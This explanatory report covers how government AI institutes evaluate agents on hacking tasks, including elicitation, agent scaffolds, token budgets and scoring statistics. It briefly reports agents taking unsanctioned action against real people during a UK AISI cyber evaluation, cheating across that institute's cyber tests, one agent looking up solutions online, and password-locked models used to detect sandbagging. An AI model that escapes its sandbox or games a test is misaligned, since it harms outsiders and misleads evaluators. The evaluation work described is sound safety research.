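# Elicitation effort and agent scaffolds in the comparison of government AI evaluations

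## How governments test AI agents and why settings affect the score

Several governments run their own tests of advanced AI models to learn whether a model can do things such as break into a computer network. Much of this work concerns agents, which are models that work towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out and reading the result. How far an agent gets depends on both the model and the tester's choices, such as how the instructions are worded and how many tries the agent gets. Two institutes that make these choices differently can report different results for the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

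### The institutes

Much of the published evidence on test settings comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable of their time) over about two years, looking at their abilities in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. It tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. Its staff do not treat the results as certifying that a model is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, they judged the science too young to give confident assurance of safety.

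The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name on its official page is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its recent model evaluations carry the name CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its job also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

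The center's standing is unsettled. Formally, it reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House arrangement was informal and recent. The center has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular systems performed, which matters most for comparing results because readers cannot adjust for undisclosed settings.

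Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. The UK became coordinator that same month, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. In July 2026 the members issued *Best Practice*, a guidance document for outside evaluators.

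The European Union takes part through its AI Office, the arm of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The EU's code of practice for these models, which the Network cites, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the thing tested, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, and the country's media and technology regulator publishes a starter kit for testing finished applications built on language models. Some members also test together. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists joint evaluations with the American institute going back to late 2024, when the two examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

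### A capture-the-flag test, step by step

Capture the flag is a training and competition format in computer security. The organiser hides a flag, usually a short string of characters, somewhere in a target system, and participants solve the exercise by finding it. UK AISI uses the format extensively. It suits many skills and levels of difficulty, and a program can check the flag without a human marker.

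Suppose the target is a small web server with a security flaw, and the flag is in a file that visitors should not be able to read. The tester first writes the task, which describes the target, the goal and the form of the answer. UK AISI also estimates how long each of its tasks would take a cyber expert. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, over a third of these estimates come from timing experts at work. The rest rely on expert judgement and could be too high or too low.

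The target and the agent's working computer run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's commands from affecting anything outside it. This isolation matters in hacking tests, where the agent will try to break into systems, but it can fail. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its test environments. The sandbox also affects the score. For example, an agent with internet access may look up a published solution.

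A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, the software around the model that runs its loop, offers it tools and manages its memory. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a way to submit an answer. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the record and sends the record back to the model, which then replies again. In the example, the agent might first list the services running on the target, then fetch the site's front page, and after some failures find a page that returns any file a visitor names. Scaffolds also differ in how they handle errors, including whether a garbled command ends the run or only uses up a turn.

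The record of a run grows with every turn, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. Long runs therefore depend on context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary so that the model can continue. If the summary leaves out a password the agent found an hour ago, the agent may have to find it again.

Testers have to stop a run at some point, and they usually do so with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (pieces of words). Some testers cap turns, hours or money instead. Such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, as UK AISI explained in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), which describes experiments it ran with the security company Irregular. Using a cap also means assuming that a larger budget would not have changed the result much.

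An attempt is one independent run at the task from a fresh start. Each answer the agent hands in during an attempt is a submission, and some tests allow several. The attempt ends when the agent submits the correct flag or runs out of submissions or budget. The tester then resets the sandbox and starts another attempt. Repetition is necessary because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The Network points out that some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

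A single attempt at a task is scored as a success or a failure. Testers can combine many attempts by averaging them into a success rate or by reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that solves a task one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%. A capability curve plots success rate against the compute the agent was allowed to use. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80%.

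Each attempt also produces a transcript, the full record of the model's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Testers need it because a correct flag does not prove the agent solved the task as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Settings vary a good deal even within one institute. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises like the one above. In July 2026, UK AISI used a cyber range for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a whole attack, from first access to final goal.

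| | Narrow cyber tasks | "The Last Ones" cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent faces | 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty | One 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 hosts |
| Token budget | 2.5 million per attempt | 100 million per attempt |
| Attempts | 5 per task | 10 |
| Reported score | Average success rate | Average step reached, and number of attempts that complete the attack |

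The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, depends heavily on the last row. In ten attempts, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once. On this evidence, Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has initial access, but it does not do so reliably.

### A score belongs to a model with its settings

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do, such as prompting, adding tools or allowing more compute. UK AISI's list of methods includes rewriting prompts, adjusting parameters such as temperature, fine-tuning (further training on a specific kind of task), bypassing the developer's safeguards, and building a better scaffold. Underelicitation means testing a model in a way that shows less ability than it has. It can result from an unclear prompt, a missing tool or a budget that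 runs out just before the agent reaches the flag. Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the skill or one of these problems lowered the result.

Six tasks in UK AISI's narrow suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The same model solved the sixth on every attempt only after UK AISI removed the token cap.

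Larger shifts are plausible. UK AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a threshold in a risk assessment. Measured results support the direction of this change. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports experiments on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, in which performance on two cyber ranges kept rising with the compute allowed, with no plateau observed.

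Results for "the same model" can depend on its version, how it is hosted and whether its safeguards are on. UK AISI got stronger results from a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than from the version it had tested before, including the first completion of both its cyber ranges. Companies that host a model for others may run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter memory, and the Network warns that the differences in capability can be material. For the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability. The public versions of those models have the safeguards switched on.

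Elicitation can also inflate a score. If a tester tunes a prompt on the same tasks used for scoring, the score partly reflects that tuning, so evaluators keep separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

A careful statement of a result includes its conditions. For example, UK AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate at 80% on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its narrow suite and that the model works in the institute's own setup with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Omitting any of these conditions makes the claim broader than the evidence. UK AISI has called for evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and found that only some organisations do.

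### What a score may be meant to show

The right settings depend on the question being tested. A tester may want to know how models compare under equal conditions, how well a model can perform at its best, or what a given kind of user would get from it.

To compare models, a tester runs them all with the same settings and accepts that those settings may be poor ones. For its time horizon estimates, UK AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it states that both choices understate what the models can do. Keeping the settings fixed lets it compare models from different years. It also had little choice but to cap the budget for the newest models, because without the cap they succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon from the existing tasks. The resulting series is useful for measuring the pace of progress but is a bad guide to how capable any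 one model is.

A government worried about a skilled and well-funded attacker needs to know the model's best performance instead, because such an attacker will not stop at the default prompt. The tester adapts every setting to the model and continues until the score stops rising. Even then, nobody can be sure that the model could not do better. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

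Estimating what a particular user would get calls for a more modest setup. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, UK AISI suggests that the prompts should reflect that inexperience, perhaps by being taken directly from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. It would also make sense to leave the safeguards on if the attacker would face them. Maximum elicitation would give the wrong answer to this question, and the Network accordingly defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities to the level relevant to what is being measured, which need not be the upper bound. An uplift study, which compares people with AI help to people with only existing tools such as internet search, is a more direct method. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about how to run these studies.

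Testing models under equal conditions conflicts with measuring each model's best performance, because the same settings do not suit every model equally well. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B scores 50% with a common scaffold, and a week of work on a scaffold for A raises its score to 60%. Reporting 60% against B's 50% would credit A with the tester's extra work, but reporting the original scores would leave out an ability that A has. Spending a week on B as well is fairer, though equal effort is not quite the same as equal conditions, since one model may improve with the first change the tester tries and the other only with the tenth. A shared token budget has a similar effect. UK AISI observed that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so a low cap tends to understate their improvement over earlier models.

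In UK AISI's study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the leading open models performed about as well under common settings as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI did not tailor its elicitation to the open models and acknowledges that it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly. It repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original budget, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that the gap does not depend on the token cap, but a scaffold built for the open models might have narrowed it.

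The Network handles the conflict by separating how a model generates outputs from how the tester scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. Generation, which covers the prompt format and settings such as reasoning effort, may need to differ. A tester who wants to know whether a specific prompt works better on one model than on another has to keep the prompt constant, but a prompt that works badly on a model reveals very little about what that model is capable of. In the capture-the-flag exercise, the tester would check the flag the same way and apply the same rule about shortcuts for every model, but could vary the instructions and the scaffold.

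The members wrote this guidance for simpler tests. It formally excludes agent evaluations, although the members add that many of its practices apply to them. Generation and scoring are harder to separate when testing agents. The number of attempts seems to belong to generation, since it determines how much the model can produce, but it is also the *k* in pass@k, which is part of scoring. The number of submissions also affects both, because an agent that may submit ten flags can guess wrong several times and still succeed. Allowing one model more attempts or submissions than another in effect changes the scoring, so it is better to keep these counts equal across models even when the prompt and scaffold differ.

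## Choosing prompts, tools and an agent scaffold

The first version of an agent is rarely good enough to test. Its prompt may be unclear, or its scaffold may drop an error message that the model needs. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute's teams follow when they improve an agent before a test. The checklist sets rules for experimental design, but it presents much of its advice on prompts and scaffolds as norms that are still changing, because elicitation is partly a craft. Guidelines from METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, give more detail on how to handle an agent's failures. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

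### Tuning an agent before the real test

The tester first measures a baseline, the score of a plain agent before any tuning. By METR's minimum standard, this agent can reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long for the model's memory. The tester also decides what the experiment will compare, for example two scaffolds with the same budget.

The tester then runs a pilot on a handful of tasks and reads the transcripts closely. The Network advises testers to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones until they trust the setup. It also suggests comparing early scores with the developer's published ones, since a large shortfall may mean the company hosting the model has misconfigured it.

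The pilot usually reveals glaring failures, which the tester fixes before trying subtler changes. METR sorts failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. In the web-server exercise from the previous section, for example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent might submit a guess with most of its budget unspent. According to METR, an attentive person with no security training should be able to spot and correct such a mistake. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the agent misunderstands how the server builds file paths. A tradeoff is a failure whose fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. If the agent checks each command so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to hurry might fix this run but cause careless errors on other tasks.

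The tester then tries different prompts and tools. UK AISI's checklist asks staff to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help and to make sure the model uses its tools properly. Trying several wordings of the same instruction is worthwhile. Researchers who had studied 14 models reported in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that agents often cope with real technical faults, such as timeouts, yet fail when someone rephrases the request. Removing a tool can also be informative. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint government exercise that varied both prompts and tools. Adding a tool can raise the score for the wrong reason. NIST found that GPT-5, when given internet access, solved tasks from Cybench (a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag exercises) in three cases by finding a solution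 online.

Knowing when to stop fixing failures is hard. METR's rule is to continue until no spurious failures remain and the tester has dealt with every major type of failure. Testers may also stop after fixing the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. This is a practical limit on effort, and a sixth fix might still have helped.

The tester keeps a record throughout of what they tried, what they dropped and why. UK AISI's researchers report both negative and positive results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. Outside readers can also use the record to see how many prompts the tester compared, which matters because a prompt that did better than two hundred others deserves less trust than one that did better than two.

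Finally, the tester freezes the settings and runs the scoring tasks. The Network's list of things to record includes the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the code, and the prompt templates. METR allows one exception to the freeze. If a spurious failure appears during scoring, the tester may fix it and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success, but real failures must stand. A reviewer can check these decisions from the transcripts, and METR treats it as a warning sign if reruns and exclusions lower the total score. That rule makes sense when the danger is a developer hiding an ability, but in a comparison between models it could favour the model whose transcripts were read most closely, so the tester should look equally hard for spurious failures in all of them.

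METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It suggests testing that declaration later by having another team try to improve the result. A more demanding check uses a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the tuning procedure works, it should recover the hidden ability without the password.

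### Why tuning and scoring need separate tasks

The highest score among many prompts is partly due to luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 70 tasks, and each prompt would solve half of such tasks in the long run. Their observed scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the prompts' results were independent, the best score would average about 61%, but the winning prompt would score only about 50% on new tasks. In practice the inflation would be smaller, though not zero, because prompts tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

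The Network therefore recommends splitting a benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common. An exploratory set of 2 to 5 tasks is for reading transcripts and trying things by hand, a tuning set of 70 to 80% of the tasks is for choosing the settings, and an evaluation set of 20 to 30% is for the final score. Nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a tester might use 5 to explore, 70 to tune and 25 to score.

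This split makes scores much less precise. If each task gets one attempt and the model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 5 points with all 100 tasks and 10 points with 25, so a 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either way) widens from 40–60% to 30–70%. If two models took separate samples of 25 tasks, their scores would have to differ by about 28 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same 25 tasks reduces the gap needed, to about 18 points if their results differ on only a fifth of the tasks.

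More attempts per task recover only part of the loss. They average out the model's inconsistency, but the 25 tasks may still be unusually easy or hard as a group. The problem is worse for smaller benchmarks. UK AISI's narrow cyber suite has 70 tasks, so this split would leave 14 to 21 for scoring, or about four at each level of difficulty.

A tester can use fewer tasks for tuning. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With 5 tasks for exploring, 30 for tuning and 65 for scoring, the interval in the example shrinks to about 12 points either way, though 30 tasks may be too few to tell good prompts from lucky ones. METR's guidelines instead assume a separate suite for development, which leaves the whole test suite for scoring. This is better when there are enough tasks, but hard cyber tasks are expensive to write.

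A random split can put two exercises with the same security flaw in different sets. They belong in the same set, because a hint added to the prompt for one will help with the other.

### What different scaffolds add and how they fail

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for "reason and act", which is little more than the basic agent loop. It leaves the model room to work in its own way, but the model must also handle problems that a fuller scaffold would catch. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a lean scaffold called PI, whose command line has no default time limit. On two benchmarks, 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never returned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well with PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands.

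Scaffolds can also fail by stepping in too early. OpenHands, a fuller open-source scaffold, stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs in Li and colleagues' study, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one case, Kimi had designed a solution but written no code when the scaffold stopped it, and the same design passed under two other scaffolds. Li and colleagues also examined 192 responses to errors in matched runs and found that the model had started the repair itself in 180 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the error in a form the model could use.

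*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other features one at a time. The study started with a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and ran it with two open-weight models on 200 tasks that require writing a whole program. Adding purpose-built tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised one model's score by 4.6 points and the other's by 3.5. Such tools can reduce clumsy editing through the command line, but each one adds a format that the model can get wrong.

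Context compaction reduced the text sent to the models by more than half, but it lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to summaries that left out requirements and debugging details the agents needed later. Long runs still need compaction, so when it begins and what it keeps are settings to tune.

Planning features prompt the agent to write down its steps before acting. A simple to-do list produced small gains for both models in Hu and colleagues' tests, but an agent may stick to a bad plan. In one run described in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. An expert's plan may not solve the problem. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), Lohrasbi gave hacking agents subtasks written by a professional penetration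 tester. In one of the two scenarios, a panel of judges still blamed planning more often than any other cause when explaining why two of the four models had difficulty.

A critic step has a model review proposed actions before the scaffold carries them out. METR's Triframe scaffold does this before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. This can catch a careless command, but it requires many more calls to the model and depends on how well the model can judge actions.

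Other scaffolds let a main agent hand work to subagents, each with a fresh memory. In Hu and colleagues' tests, subagents designed for the task, such as one that compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, gave the largest gains of any single feature, at 5.9 and 4.5 points. Subagents with general software roles, such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores and increased the text one model had to read by half.

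Developers' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, combine many of these features and come with long instructions tuned to the company's models. Because these products are built for use with a person present, models can behave oddly in automated tests. METR saw GPT-5 finish runs in Codex by offering more help to a user who did not exist.

### Holding the model fixed and changing the scaffold

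UK AISI's post repeats a 2023 estimate that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more compute. The comparison is useful because a better scaffold costs far less than extra training compute. But the estimate averages over several techniques and describes models that are now old, so it can't be used as a multiplier for current scores.

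Two later papers also suggested large gains, though neither isolated the scaffold's effect. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), from Palisade Research, reported a score of 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at high-school level, using different prompts, more tools and repeated attempts. The score rose steadily over weeks of work. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported improving an agent's score on the same benchmark by more than 40% relative to its baseline, using only eight hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

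Recent studies measure the effect of scaffolds by running the same models on the same tasks under different ones. They report gains in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into training compute. Li and colleagues paired five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex, each with its own company's models. The results for two of the models on 63 hard command-line tasks were as follows.

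| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 solved | 31 solved | +8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 solved | 33 solved | −17 |
| openJiuwen | 26 solved | 34 solved | −13 |
| PI | 19 solved | 38 solved | −30 |

It is safe to conclude that the size of the gap between the models depends heavily on the scaffold. Li and colleagues also conclude that the ranking reverses, but the evidence for a strict reversal is weaker than the table suggests. GPT's lead under PI is more than three times its standard error, while Claude's lead under OpenHands rests on five tasks and is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points. Claude may therefore not be the better model under OpenHands.

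*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions, with hypotheses registered in advance. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points if attempts affected by a software fault are excluded, or by 14 points if they count as failures. Part of this gap may come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to these models as testers normally run them.

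Other studies find that the choice of scaffold has a much smaller effect. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5, and found no significant difference in either model's time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

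*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 software repairs. The best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart for two of the models and 7.5 points apart for the third, Inkling. Across all the runs, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, but even the choice of model explained only 2.7%. Most of these systems solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for any setting to matter, so the 0.3% figure understates the scaffold's importance.

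Some models are also more sensitive to the scaffold than others. GLM-5.1's success rate on the office-style workflows in *PolyWorkBench* (2026) varied by less than 1 point across four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by 22.5 points. A small effect in one model is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small in another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models and found that none was best for every model.

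A tester cannot assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less for the next generation of models. Hu and colleagues found that on software repairs, the advantage of a full-featured scaffold over a minimal one fell from 6 points for an older Qwen model to 2.7 for a newer one. When the task was writing whole programs, however, only the newest models consistently benefited from the full-featured scaffold. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive but found no such trend.

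More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can come close to a full-featured one. The developer's own scaffold is also not always the best choice for its model. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT.

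Most of this evidence concerns software and office work. Hacking agents have many of the same failures, such as hung commands and malformed tool calls, so scaffolds probably affect their results too, but the numbers from software and office work can't be assumed to hold for hacking.

### One shared scaffold or the best for each model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two ways to compare models fairly ("harness" is another word for scaffold). A tester can use one disclosed scaffold for every model, or run every model under several scaffolds and report how the results vary. The second method lets the tester split the variation in scores into three parts:

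total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the scaffold + variance due to the combination

A shared scaffold is fair if it affects every model's score equally. For example, a scaffold that adds 10 points to every model does not change the ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when the scaffold helps some models and hinders others.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, scaffolds often matter at least as much as the choice between comparable models. This claim can be tested with Li and colleagues' results on 63 command-line tasks. Across all five models and the four scaffolds used with every model, the model accounts for about 88% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 2% and the particular pairing of the two for 10%. But two of the models were much weaker than the others. Among the three stronger ones, the model accounts for 48%, the scaffold for 11% and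 the pairing for 41%. Some of that 41% is chance, because each score comes from a single scored run of the 63 tasks. Even so, a shared scaffold looks adequate for separating strong models from weak ones but risky for ranking models of similar strength.

A shared scaffold takes little work, is easy to repeat, and prevents testers from favouring the model they know best. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and much less on the others in the same study. But a poorly chosen scaffold can make a model seem much less capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software repairs with a scaffold built for that work and 34% with a general-purpose one.

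Choosing the best scaffold for each model reduces that risk but brings back the problem of luck, because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for a model that got more tries. The tester should therefore give every model the same list of scaffolds and the same amount of tuning, choose each model's scaffold on the tuning tasks, and score the model with that scaffold on the evaluation set. Also reporting results under a common scaffold takes one extra run per model. If the two rankings agree, readers can have more confidence in the order. If they disagree, the tester should say that the order depends on the scaffold.

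Heavy tuning could still overstate what a model can do. METR's warning signs of overfitting are a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks, and different kinds of failure in the two sets. If either appears, METR suggests also testing an agent tuned less closely, since overfitting can also lower the test score. But separate test tasks do not catch every form of overfitting. If the same authors wrote all the tasks, a prompt may be fitted to their habits and work equally well on both sets, then fail against a real network.

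Testers may instead tune an agent less than an attacker would. Wei and colleagues point out that hacking often gives clear feedback on whether an attempt has worked, which lets an attacker keep improving an agent. A criminal group that wants to break into one widely used product can build a copy and tune an agent against it for weeks. For that threat, an agent fitted closely to its target is realistic. The tester should report its score as the result of an attack with time to prepare, not as the model's ability to break into an unfamiliar network.

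## Setting the token budget

Even a well-tuned agent fails if it runs out of tokens before it finishes. A very high cap avoids this problem but makes the test expensive, and much of the extra money goes on attempts that would fail anyway. To choose a budget, the tester needs a rough idea of how much the score would change with more tokens.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent uses tokens to carry out the steps of a task, and also to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. In the web-server exercise, finding the flaw and reading the flag takes a minimum number of commands, and every wrong guess adds more. If the tokens run out before the agent reads the flag, it scores zero, whether it was stuck or two commands away.

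Token use usually grows faster than the number of turns, because a budget that covers all input and output counts the whole transcript again each time the scaffold sends it to the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the usual limits of 50 and 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, correspond to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Five times as many turns therefore used about 34 times as many tokens. Context compaction slows this growth.

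The unit of the cap therefore matters too. A turn limit favours a model that packs several commands into each turn. A time limit penalises a model whose server responds slowly, though server speed has nothing to do with the model's skill.

Any of these caps limits agents most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the time a skilled human takes to complete a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of the institute's own hacking tasks. The tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A cap with plenty of room for one-hour tasks may therefore stop an agent partway through a ten-hour one. Because the pattern appears even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, wasteful agents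 are probably not the main explanation.

The relationship is loose and covers only tasks that some agent solved. Tasks that need more tokens than anyone allowed are missing, so long tasks could need more tokens than it suggests. UK AISI also gives a rougher guide: a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Those figures are best read as a loose illustration, because they rise much faster than the fitted exponent, which implies that a 40-hour week of work needs at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

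Some models also need far fewer tokens than human completion times would suggest. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although each task would take an expert at least eight hours.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to allow long runs. Many models plateaued early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, and a joint government exercise in 2025 found little benefit even from 5 million tokens. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed for hacking tasks. Each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both kept long runs within the model's memory, and UK AISI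 did this with context compaction.

Larger token budgets raised success rates for old and new models, and the newer ones gained more. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. According to UK AISI, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the budgets testers typically allowed.

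The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, gaining 3 points over a 10-million-token budget takes another 10 million tokens per attempt, the next 3 points take 20 million more, and the 3 after that take 40 million more.

Individual runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI paid about $10 for the average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's runs cost an average of under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few hard challenges approaching $100. Evaluations become expensive because runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 for one model under one scaffold, and comparing four scaffolds would cost $14,000.

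The study is strong evidence that budgets of a few million tokens were too small for these models on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about exact success rates because, as UK AISI acknowledges, the samples were too small to estimate them precisely. The researchers also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold. But older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget seems to depend at least partly on the model.

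### How to read a capability curve

A tester does not need separate runs for every budget. It is enough to run every attempt up to the highest cap and note the token count at which it first succeeds. The height of the capability curve at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

y(*t*) = attempts that first succeed within *t* tokens / all attempts

One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. The smaller scores are slightly artificial, because an agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens might take shortcuts that an agent with 50 million would not. If a tester plans to tell agents their budget, it is worth checking one low budget with separate runs.

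If the curve is still climbing at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

The numerator is the gain in percentage points between half the cap and the full cap. Dividing it by log10(2), about 0.301, converts the gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 60% of attempts by 5 million tokens and 62% by 10 million, then g = 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth, so this curve is clearly still rising. At the same slope, the model would reach about 69% at 100 million tokens, but the slope may not hold.

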